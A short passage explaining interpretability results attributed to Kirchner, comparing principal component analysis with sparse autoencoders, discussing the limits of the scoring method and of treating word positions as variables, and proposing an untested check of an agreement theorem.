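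Principal component analysis clearly beat the sparse autoencoder on a task where the shared information was which of 50 words had appeared. The sparse autoencoder used its few features to recognise individual words, while principal component analysis used them to divide the whole list roughly. With only four yes-or-no features, dividing the list conveys more information. A method therefore scores well when its assumptions fit the data. The score is useful for comparing methods, but it is weaker evidence that either has found the right concepts.

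Kirchner's results also depended on taking the positions in a passage as given variables. On random passages of web text, no method did appreciably better than storing each word separately, probably because a position such as "the fifth word" has no consistent role. Phrases or clauses might work better as variables, but someone would have to choose them.

Kirchner has not yet tested the agreement theorem. One could do so by training pairs of sparse autoencoders from different random starting points, scoring them, and checking whether the better-scoring pairs assign the same concepts to the same parts of the text.
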